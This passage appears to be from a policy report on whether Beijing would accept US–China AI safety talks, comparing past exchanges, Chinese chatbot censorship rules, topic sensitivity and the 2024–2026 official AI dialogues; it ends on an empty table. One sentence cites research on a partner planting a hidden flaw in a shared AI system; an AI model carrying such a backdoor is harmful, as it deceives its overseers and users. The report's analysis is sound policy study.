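Beijing had signed its agreement with Washington the previous autumn, so the speech can't have influenced that decision. But China still had to conclude agreements with other members and did not join until December 2001, which gave its leaders 21 months after the speech to withdraw. They went ahead even though the commitments were broad. Chinese tariffs were to fall by half or more in many sectors within five years, American companies would be able to sell and distribute in China without going through the government, and an international body could rule against Chinese trade policy. Jiang Zemin, who led the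 party throughout, had himself warned of foreign plots to Westernize China.

Chinese leaders presented WTO membership as part of reform and opening. Clinton thought they knew that competition might bring unemployment, unrest and demands for freedom, but feared that without foreign investment the economy would create too few jobs, which could be even more destabilizing. Clinton was promoting the agreement, and his explanation is not Beijing's own, but it fits what Beijing did.

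Chinese leaders may also have discounted the speech because Clinton needed votes in Congress. Even a president who cared only about exports would have had good reason to make the same promise, so the leaders could learn little about his motives from it.

The size of the gain matters even more. If the benefit of wide talks in the earlier example were 40 instead of 9, Beijing would choose them even when it was certain of bad intentions, because they would still be worth 10 to it, against 2 for narrow talks. WTO entry therefore shows that a declared hope need not stop a wide exchange, but it doesn't rule out that the hope makes one less attractive to Beijing. Safety talks offer China no comparable economic gain to offset that.

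Beijing also kept control of what worried it most, continuing to censor the internet as it opened its markets. Clinton acknowledged the censorship but predicted that it would fail.

### Legal reform and human rights dialogues

Western legal programs usually had a milder stated aim, the rule of law, which Beijing could endorse as it understood the term. The Ford Foundation opened an office in Beijing in 1988, hosted by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and supported legal education and legal aid. In October 1997 Clinton and Jiang agreed to cooperate on law, including the training of judges and lawyers. China had good reason to accept help even from people who hoped that courts would one day restrain the party, because it needed commercial law and competent courts for a market economy and later to carry out its WTO commitments.

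The authorities were far less patient when foreign money reached lawyers who challenged the state. In January 2016 police detained Peter Dahlin, a Swede whose small organization trained and funded such lawyers, on suspicion of endangering state security. State television broadcast his confession and the government expelled him. That year the American Bar Association gave a human rights award to Wang Yu, a lawyer police had detained. It closed its Beijing office around the time the new law on foreign NGOs took effect. The Ford Foundation, which a party journal had named in 2012 as an instrument of cultural infiltration, registered under the law and stayed.

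Ford's survival suggests that official suspicion doesn't by itself determine what happens to a group. It doesn't show that declared aims are harmless, because Ford and Dahlin's group differed in their work, size and Chinese friends as well as in what they said.

Human rights dialogues are openly political because they aim to change how China treats its citizens. The EU has held one with China since 1995. EEAS's *39th EU-China Human Rights Dialogue* (2024), a press release from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that a round took place in Chongqing on June 16, 2024, after a side visit to Tibet. According to WORLD's *EU representatives meet with Chinese leaders to discuss human rights*, the Europeans raised forced labor and the freedoms of expression, assembly and religion, and appealed on behalf of named prisoners. Their hosts let them visit a prison in Tibet but did not grant their request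 to speak with individual prisoners.

The talks therefore covered a wide range of subjects but allowed very little access. EEAS's *China* notes that the Chinese co-chair of the next round, in Brussels in June 2025, came from the Foreign Ministry's department for international organizations and conferences. Diplomats from that department can keep hearing complaints about prisons, but they have no authority over prisons. The two sides agreed to meet again in China in 2026.

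Beijing's stated objection is to interference. At the 2024 round of the human rights dialogue, it formally protested the EU's annual human rights report, according to Asia Business Daily's *China-EU Clash in Human Rights Dialogue*. In October 2026 the Chinese mission to the EU accused the European Parliament of "grossly interfering in China's internal affairs", according to Global Times' *Chinese Mission to EU firmly opposes European Parliament report* (2026). The accusation did not come with a break, and in the same statement the mission asked the EU to keep cooperation as the defining feature of relations. In May 2026 a European Parliament delegation had held its first meeting with Chinese legislators in China since Beijing lifted restrictions on the Parliament in 2025, and had raised human rights there, according to the European Parliament (2026).

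Breaks in these exchanges have tended to follow public censure. Beijing suspended its human rights dialogue with Washington in 2004 after the United States decided to sponsor a critical resolution at the United Nations. The European dialogue lapsed between 2019 and 2023, a period that included the pandemic and an exchange of sanctions over Xinjiang. Both dialogues had liberalizing aims from the start. Human rights organizations have long argued that Beijing accepts private dialogues to avoid public condemnation, which would explain why it tolerates their purpose as long as they stay private.

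### The foreign NGO law

Before 2017, most foreign NGOs in China had no clear way to register. Some registered as businesses, and many worked informally through Chinese partners. A law that took effect on January 1, 2017 put them under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, while Chinese NGOs stayed under the Ministry of Civil Affairs.

According to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, a foreign group that wants an office must find a government department or an approved official organization to sponsor it before it can apply to the provincial police. A group without an office can run projects of up to a year, but a state body or another qualifying Chinese partner must file the plans at least 15 days ahead. The law bars foreign groups from political activity, and it forbids Chinese people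 and organizations to take money from a foreign group that has not registered or filed.

The law's stated purpose is to regulate and guide foreign groups, protect their rights and promote exchange. Western governments and rights groups thought it treated foreign groups as "a criminal threat" and would force many to leave, according to a news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. Police can question a group's staff, inspect its documents and seal its premises. A few months after the law took effect, only about 1 percent of the foreign groups believed to be active had registered, and thousands might have been operating without clear legal status, according to Gan in *Why foreign NGOs are struggling with new Chinese law*.

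Registration has since recovered, at least for some kinds of group. Using police data, ChinaFile counted 611 offices on July 1, 2022. Morgan Lewis reports 728 for March 2026, 19 percent more. It also reports 62 new offices in 2025, the most in five years.

These figures don't show how many groups the law drove out. A common estimate put the number of foreign NGOs before 2017 at about 7,000, roughly ten times the number of offices now registered. But nobody had counted carefully, and the estimate included groups that never had an office and can now file single projects instead. The number of offices is also a poor measure of what the groups in them may do. Conventus Law lists two accountancy bodies and the American Heart Association among the newcomers of 2024, and it's very unlikely that any of them set out to democratize China.

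Open refusals are rare. In May 2019 ChinaFile wrote in *Foreign NGO Representative Office* that it knew of no group that the police had explicitly turned down. The police seldom need to refuse anyone, because a group without a sponsor can't apply. Morgan Lewis reports that potential sponsors hesitate, partly because they fear liability for a foreign group's activities. An organization that promotes legal rights may never hear back from the department it asked to be its sponsor, and nobody will record this as a rejection.

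Shanghai has begun to remove that obstacle for groups in economics and technology. Its Pudong district now helps them find sponsors and lets them charge reasonable fees. Since January 2026, authorities in the city's Lin-gang area have been able to sponsor such groups themselves, reimburse half of some costs (up to 2 million yuan for a global event) and arrange access to the international internet for research. The national law also leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals and scientific institutes to other rules.

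The law requires even accountants to register with the police, which fits the view that Beijing expects subversion from foreigners in general. But the suspicion seems uneven, since local officials are paying foreign technology groups to come while rights groups struggle to find a sponsor. Officials may be sorting groups by their aims, their field of work, or what China gains from them, and the registration figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

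### The talks suspended in 2022

Beijing has also cut off exchanges that had no liberalizing aims, for reasons other than fear of subversion. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 over Beijing's objections. On August 5, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs canceled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended five other kinds of contact, on the return of illegal migrants, legal assistance, transnational crime, narcotics and climate change (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). The announcement gave the visit as the only reason. *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi* (Wang, 2022) reports that the ministry later called the measures justified and not excessive.

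Pelosi had described her trip as support for a democracy, so political values weren't entirely absent. But Beijing's complaint concerned its claim to Taiwan, and none of the eight channels existed to liberalize China. Beijing even halted the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which had the narrow purpose of helping the two armed forces avoid accidents at sea and in the air.

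Beijing seems to have chosen targets that let it apply pressure with little harm to itself, since the ministry's list leaves out trade, where China had more to lose. Climate talks resumed within months, but regular military talks did not resume until Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

China had pulled back in similar ways before 2022. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the AI dialogue for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, recalls that it did so after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. When the US defense secretary used a crisis line during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

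### Comparing the responses

| Case | What outsiders declared | Width | What Beijing did | Reason it gave | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soros's China fund, 1986–89 | Opening closed societies | Grants open to many applicants | Ordered closure, then supervised it | None in public; a CIA plot, internally | Attack on Zhao's faction |
| WTO entry, 2001 | Economic freedom leading to political change | Very wide in trade | Joined, but kept censorship | Reform and opening | Large economic gain; speech aimed at Congress |
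| Legal-reform programs, from the 1980s | Rule of law, sometimes human rights | Wide on courts and commercial law | Supervised most, expelled some | State security, in Dahlin's case | Need for working courts; crackdown on rights lawyers |
| Human rights dialogues, from the 1990s | Better treatment of Chinese citizens | Many subjects, little access | Kept access narrow, with some breaks | Interference in internal affairs | Wish to avoid public censure |
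| Foreign NGO law, from 2017 | Anything from legal rights to accounting standards | Most fields except politics | Supervised through the police | Regulation and exchange | Earlier lack of rules; fear of color revolutions |
| Talks suspended in 2022 | No liberalizing aim | Eight official channels | Refused | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Pressure on Washington |

Beijing usually responds to exchanges with liberalizing aims by supervising them. The human rights dialogues restrict access but cover a broad range of subjects. The clearest refusal in the table involved talks that had no liberalizing aims, so a canceled AI meeting would be poor evidence that hopes for democracy had frightened Beijing.

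The Soros fund offers the best support for keeping political hopes quiet, because its sponsor's reputation put his Chinese partners in danger. But his openness also served as a defense, and his partners' enemies wanted to bring down Zhao anyway. The police registration of harmless foreign groups supports the view that Beijing's suspicion doesn't depend on what outsiders say. WTO entry, Shanghai's subsidies and Beijing's tolerance of private human rights talks support the view that Beijing's interests determine how it treats exchanges. None of these cases tests whether Beijing worries more about containment than subversion, because none threatened to slow China's technological progress, and WTO membership helped speed it up.

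Beijing's interests seem to explain more of the pattern than sponsors' declared hopes do, but six cases are weak evidence. They are also famous cases, and exchanges become famous by taking place or by collapsing in public. If a Chinese ministry had ignored a proposal in 1995 because its sponsor talked about democracy, the proposal would probably have left no trace, so the table may understate refusals. The leadership has also changed. Officials around Zhao approved the Soros fund in an afternoon, which few of Xi's officials would risk doing.

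The hardest problem in interpreting these cases is that exchanges with declared liberalizing aims also tend to be broader. People who want to change a society design broad programs that work through grants, lawyers and civic groups, while officers who want to prevent collisions at sea ask for a meeting on that subject. When Beijing supervises the first kind more closely, it may be reacting to the sponsors' declared aims or to the breadth of their programs. A narrow technical exchange whose sponsor publicly expected it to liberalize China would help separate the two explanations, but none of the six cases fits that description.

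## Which parts of AI safety touch the party's rule

A dialogue on AI safety can be narrow and technical, even if its sponsor hopes for more. Engineers can test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, or whether its operators can still shut it down, without discussing politics. But safety work also determines which questions a model refuses to answer, and in China the party claims the right to decide that. How much suspicion the talks attract will therefore depend partly on which parts of AI safety they cover.

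### Forbidden speech as a safety problem

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 4 requires companies and users to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom, as the party understands them. It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. A Chinese developer therefore has to stop its chatbot from writing essays in favor of Taiwanese independence, much as it would stop it from giving instructions for a bomb. Chinese regulators call keeping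 such material out of AI outputs "content security".

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt institutions that develop models without offering them to the public there. Chinese and foreign scientists could therefore test an unreleased model together without breaking this clause, though other security laws would still apply.

A national standard in force since November 1, 2025, sets out how companies should check their models. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, the standard lists 31 safety risks and puts violations of core socialist values at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They must also file a model with the regulator before launching it. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write sample questions in which advocacy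 of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power and negative foreign opinion of China counts as a possible security risk.

Colville asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and replied that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model suggested some programs but also promoted the government's own. A few prompts can't show how consistently the companies censor their models, but these answers are what one would expect from the rules.

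The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a nonbinding document that two bodies under the internet regulator published in September 2025, covers much more than speech. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European guide to Chinese standards, describes the main additions as a finer classification of risks and a system for grading them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks. Besides the familiar concern with "information content", the drafters warn that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. They recommend removing sensitive weapons data from training material and installing "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They also expect demand for traditional labor to fall significantly.

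Sheehan and Singer conclude that politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser reasons, and they doubt this will change. But they think the drafters wrote the framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later. That makes the warnings about catastrophe more credible than they would be in a document for diplomats. However, China Daily quoted an expert who presented the framework as a step toward international norms.

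Colville is warier of this apparent convergence. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge that Western researchers took as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risks. Ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard that puts core socialist values first, so he suspects they meant something different by "safety". They could have meant both political control and preventing catastrophes. The party wants to control what people read, but it also has its own reasons to fear an engineered virus or an AI that nobody controls. Foreigners can talk to Beijing about those dangers, but the regulators they meet will also consider forbidden opinions a danger.

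Later measures have added to this approach. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to stronger AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The draft protects children and requires a person to step in when a user threatens suicide, but it also requires training data to reflect core socialist values.

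### Chinese papers on AI and Western values

Some Chinese academics argue that foreign AI models carry Western values into China. Yang Xiaotong (2025), a researcher at Zhejiang University's School of Philosophy, attributes this to the text that models learn from in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* (roughly, "The ideological metaphors of generative AI and responses to their risks"). According to an Alibaba white paper Yang cites, 59.8 percent of online text was in English and only 1.3 percent was in Chinese. Yang concludes that models like ChatGPT have a Western-centered slant, and that Marxism is too rare in their data to keep its authority. Yang recommends making the party's "mainstream ideology" the core standard for checking training data.

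The figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Yang draws. They describe the languages of the internet, not the training data of any particular model, and English text includes a lot of criticism of the West. Chinese developers also train on English text, so replacing ChatGPT with a domestic product wouldn't remove the problem. Yang concedes part of this by noting that DeepSeek uses the same kind of technology as ChatGPT. Yang also spends much of the article blaming capitalism and technology companies more than Western governments. The article ends with a call for countries to govern digital technology together, so fear of Western values in AI is evidently compatible with support for international talks.

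Teachers of literature have taken up the theme too. Wang (2026), who teaches English literature in Shanghai, writes in *On the Ideological and Political Education in Foreign Literature Courses* that the main task of such education is to resist the "large-scale online transplantation of Western ideologies". Wang blames recommendation algorithms and blockchain, a method of keeping shared digital records. Blockchain is an unlikely way to spread an ideology, so naming it suggests that Wang knows the political vocabulary better than the technology.

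The most direct accusation comes from Liu Weibing of Fudan University's School of Marxism, who writes in *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范* (roughly, "How ideological risks arise in the age of AI and how to prevent them") that some Western countries use their technical and financial strength to infiltrate China ideologically (Liu, 2024). The passage is short, and the article is mostly about profit and algorithms.

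These papers are weak evidence of policy. Chinese universities run schools of Marxism to teach and develop the party's ideology, and much of the writing on AI and ideology comes from those schools or from journals in their field. Yang and Wang work elsewhere, but Yang wrote for the journal *Studies on Marxism* and Wang's subject is ideological education. Scholars in this field are more or less expected to find ideological danger in a new technology, and nothing suggests that any of these writers helps decide what Chinese diplomats may discuss.

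Scholars of international relations tend to describe the danger as one between states. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security"), argue that any country could use AI to produce huge amounts of material for "cognitive warfare", and that this will raise the risk of conflict. If so, Washington and Beijing face the same threat and could in principle discuss limits on it. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, scholars at Huaqiao University also warned in *A Reshaped World?* that ideological penetration through such systems is subtler than in earlier contests between powers.

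Similar language has reached technical meetings. *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防* (roughly, "Generative AI is speeding up: how to guard against new challenges"), a *Global Times* report on a cybersecurity conference in January 2026, includes "ideological penetration" in a list of about ten problems, between the misuse of AI's abilities and defects in the models. But the talk it described at length, by the engineer Wu Jiangxing, was about insecure computers and models that make things up.

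All these writers see the danger in AI products or in how a hostile state might use them. None describes AI safety meetings as a means of infiltration. Their argument would matter most if foreigners proposed common rules for models' values. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark about "U.S. values" came close to such a proposal.

### Three attempts to find common ground

Three Western studies help sort the topics of a possible dialogue, though none measured political sensitivity. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and pulled out 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. They then judged how far the two countries agreed on each.

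Agreement was strong on the need for reliable products and for telling users how a system works. It was moderate on biased outputs, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, and weak on privacy. The paper recommended that governments discuss national security risks and that standards bodies work separately on the safety of ordinary commercial products.

The documents are old for this field, and the American side of the comparison relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Kimmel, the former diplomat, warns that the two governments may use "secure and controllable" AI to mean different things, one protecting users and the other protecting its own technology and security from foreigners.

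*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses whether each kind of joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in a shared system. It finds two areas relatively easy: research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, such as a common standard for reporting incidents. It considers joint evaluations and shared computing infrastructure harder. These criteria don't include ideology and would apply to any pair of rivals, including two democracies.

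Kimmel polled 7 former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and 6 participants in Track II dialogues, which bring together experts who don't formally represent their governments. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value and for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make real progress. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined were AI help with weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

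Thirteen people are too few for small differences between topics to mean much, and Kimmel found them through his own contacts and referrals. A topic can also get a low feasibility rating for reasons other than political sensitivity. A former official might rate it low because Washington would refuse to share information, or because a crisis over Taiwan could end the talks.

The three studies are not fully independent. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers, and Kimmel took some of his topics from the first. If the studies agree, it may be partly because the same people drew up the list of options.

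### From nuclear control to the values of models

A subject touches party rule if discussing it would call into question the state's censorship or surveillance of its citizens, or give foreigners a say in either. Foreign access to Chinese institutions also makes a subject sensitive, because the security services distrust contacts they can't supervise. The table ranks subjects from least to most sensitive, based on a judgment of these factors, and its last column lists what the three studies add.

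| Subject | How it touches party rule | Findings that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control | Hardly at all | Former officials gave it better than even odds (Kimmel) |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Little, until the talks turn to who counts as an extremist | Near the top for feasibility and value combined (Kimmel) |
| Incident warnings | Somewhat, because they reveal failures at home | A shared reporting standard need not expose secrets (Bucknall and colleagues) |
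| Model evaluation | Depends on the test questions | Both countries want tests, but of different things (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| Outside inspection | Considerably, because foreigners enter Chinese institutions | Inspectors could learn more than they came to check (Bucknall and colleagues) |
| Surveillance | Directly | Agreement on privacy is weak (Siddiqui and colleagues) |
| Whose values models should hold | Directly | The two sides will never agree on censorship (Kimmel) |

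Nuclear control comes first because it has nothing to do with how the party governs. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to change anything at home. The subject still involves many military secrets, and checking that a missile force obeys the principle would be extremely hard, though stating it is easy. Kimmel also thinks China is trying to match American nuclear strength before it negotiates limits.

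Talks about terrorists and criminals can go well as long as they concern pathogens, poisons and computer attacks. They become political if the two sides exchange names of suspects. The Chinese sample questions list academic research and public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism", so Beijing could ask an American company for information about an "extremist" user whom Americans would call a scholar or a dissident. The governments could avoid this by discussing which AI abilities are dangerous no matter who uses them.

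Incident warnings raise a similar problem of definition. Bucknall and colleagues point out that governments have to settle which kinds of incident to report, how serious they must be, and who receives the details. Under the Chinese standard, a chatbot that endorses Taiwanese independence fails a safety requirement. But Beijing would hardly want to report that answer to Washington, so the two governments could leave political speech out of the definition. A bigger difficulty is that a warning may embarrass officials who would rather keep an accident quiet.

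Model evaluation is the most mixed case. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its early safety tests but filed them under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the academy was testing whether a model produces forbidden text. American evaluators would test whether the model makes it easier to build a weapon than an internet search does. A joint test could use the American approach without touching politics. It would also be more useful, because a model can refuse to name a poison and still help with an innocent-looking step in making it.

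Safety tests that avoid secrets can raise political questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals who want to protect military information could test whether models produce false or biased content instead of how well they attack computers. That might be sensible for two democracies, but in China the party decides what is false about Taiwan, Xinjiang or 1989, and testers can't measure bias on those subjects without first agreeing on an unbiased answer. Testing hacking skill exposes more technology but doesn't require that agreement.

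Countries can allow inspections without giving foreigners free access to a data center. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow unarmed surveillance flights with sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host may check the aircraft beforehand or provide its own. An equivalent for AI might be a device that records only how much computing power a company has used, without access to the model's answers or training data. Inspectors who could read the training data would learn which subjects the developers had censored. Even a simple device would probably require occasional visits by foreign technicians, which is why inspection ranks below evaluation.

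China and the United States also differ on who should audit AI systems. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents favor checks by independent outsiders, while Chinese ones usually treat a third party as an option for companies that lack the staff to test their own systems. A foreign inspector would therefore be asking for independence that Chinese companies don't have to grant even to other Chinese organizations.

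Surveillance and values come last because a serious discussion of either would be about how China is ruled. Some Western researchers count AI that helps an authoritarian government control information as a catastrophic risk in itself. Chinese negotiators who accepted that definition would be calling their own government's policy a catastrophic risk.

The methods behind those policies are easier to share. Developers everywhere use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave as they want. The same technique can teach a model to refuse questions about nerve agents or about Tiananmen. Engineers could discuss how well it works without agreeing on what a model should refuse. Western researchers might be the ones to object, because better methods of control would also improve censorship and because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, this technique can make models more capable as well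 as safer.

Social subjects, like technical ones, can be safe for Beijing to discuss. Xiao Qian proposed two, the protection of children and the effects of AI on jobs, that may be the least sensitive on her list. Neither requires a company to reveal its model or a ministry to admit foreign inspectors. A government can also protect children and workers without giving its citizens more political freedom.

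Even so, Beijing would want to choose which parts of these subjects to discuss. Its draft rules for companion chatbots cover both the protection of children and political control of training data. Officials could compare ways to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm without discussing training data. They could also exchange forecasts of job losses, but they are unlikely to share figures on protests by laid-off workers.

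### Which subjects a declared hope could remove

If subjects differ this much, a sponsor's declared hope should affect some more than others. In the earlier example, Beijing initially put the chance of subversion at 0.3, then lowered it to 0.18 after silence or raised it to 0.56 after a declaration. Suppose each subject on the agenda is worth 2 to Beijing, and a subverter could do damage of 1 through talks on nuclear control, 6 through joint evaluations and 20 through talks on models' values. Beijing accepts a subject if its benefit exceeds the expected damage.

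| Subject | Damage from a subverter | Net gain after silence | Net gain after a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Joint evaluations | 6 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Values of models | 20 | −1.5 | −9.3 |

Nuclear control stays on the agenda with or without a declaration by the sponsor, and the values of models stay off it. Only joint evaluations depend on what the sponsor says. On these illustrative numbers, a declaration removes subjects from the agenda if their damage is between about 3.6 and 11.3. Discretion would therefore do little for advocates who want to discuss nuclear weapons and nothing for those who want to discuss censorship, but it could matter to people who hope to test models together.

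If Beijing starts at 0.9 instead, a declaration by the sponsor removes only subjects with damage between about 2.1 and 2.4 from the agenda, and joint evaluations are excluded with or without the declaration.

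## What the official US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 show

American and Chinese officials have met about AI under both Biden and Trump, so their talks offer a rough test of the three answers. If Beijing narrows talks because Americans say they hope for political change in China, the agenda should have widened once Washington said less about democracy. If Beijing expects subversion whatever Americans say, the agenda should have stayed narrow throughout. If the talks depend on each government's interests, they should have taken place when both saw a common danger and trade relations were calm.

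### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials held the first round in Geneva on May 14, 2024. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the summaries each government published the next day. The Americans said they had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese said they had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" on AI. Both sides called the talks constructive and agreed that AI carries risks.

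The American officials did not explain which misuse of AI they meant. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, interprets the term as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. If so, American officials criticized China's governance at the first meeting. But they said the talks were meant to manage competition responsibly, and did not mention changing China.

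The two delegations were badly matched. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and two economic agencies. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese had sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

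Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing sent diplomats because it saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. This is a simpler explanation than suspicion, which might also lead a government to send diplomats, to keep its engineers away from Americans. The Chinese team was also trying to add a subject to the agenda by raising export controls.

The governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but did not hold it before Biden left office. At their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi reached the understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that this was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. The governments had negotiated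 only when and how to announce it. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* judged the results of the talks "modest".

### The gap under Trump

Official AI talks then stopped. A former American official recalls in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. That October in South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce, but it did not lead to an AI dialogue.

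Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds an institutional reason for the gap. The Geneva channel had depended on generalists at the White House and the State Department, with no technical agency supporting it, and it did not survive the change of administration. None of these accounts describes Beijing rejecting an American proposal in the first 15 months of Trump's term.

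### How the talks resumed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that the company would not release the model to the public. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a US Treasury official said on April 24 that AI would be on the agenda of the coming Beijing summit. The newspaper story that quotes the former official attributes this reversal to alarm in both capitals over Mythos.

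Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14, 2026. On May 19 China's Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Washington issued no matching statement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC about a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

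Bessent had expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported in July that Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whom Asia Society describes as one of the party's most important enforcers of ideological discipline.

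Instead the job went to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States. He met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports on the trade consultations and discusses AI only in its last sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

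Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House announced the incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated on the channel in the meetings before the summit. Berkowitz adds that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each government would have to tell the other.

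CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Three days after the visit ended, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

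### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

Bessent set out his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. He thus treated those differences as something to manage, and the article does not mention any hope that China's system would change.

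Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

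These two phrases differ in scope. A missile-defense system that fires automatically at incoming rockets would break a rule about "any" military decision, but perhaps not one about "major" actions. The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions, so it's unclear whether Beijing thinks it accepted either rule. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments had also promised a round of the AI dialogue for November, but neither Xinhua's report nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

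| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
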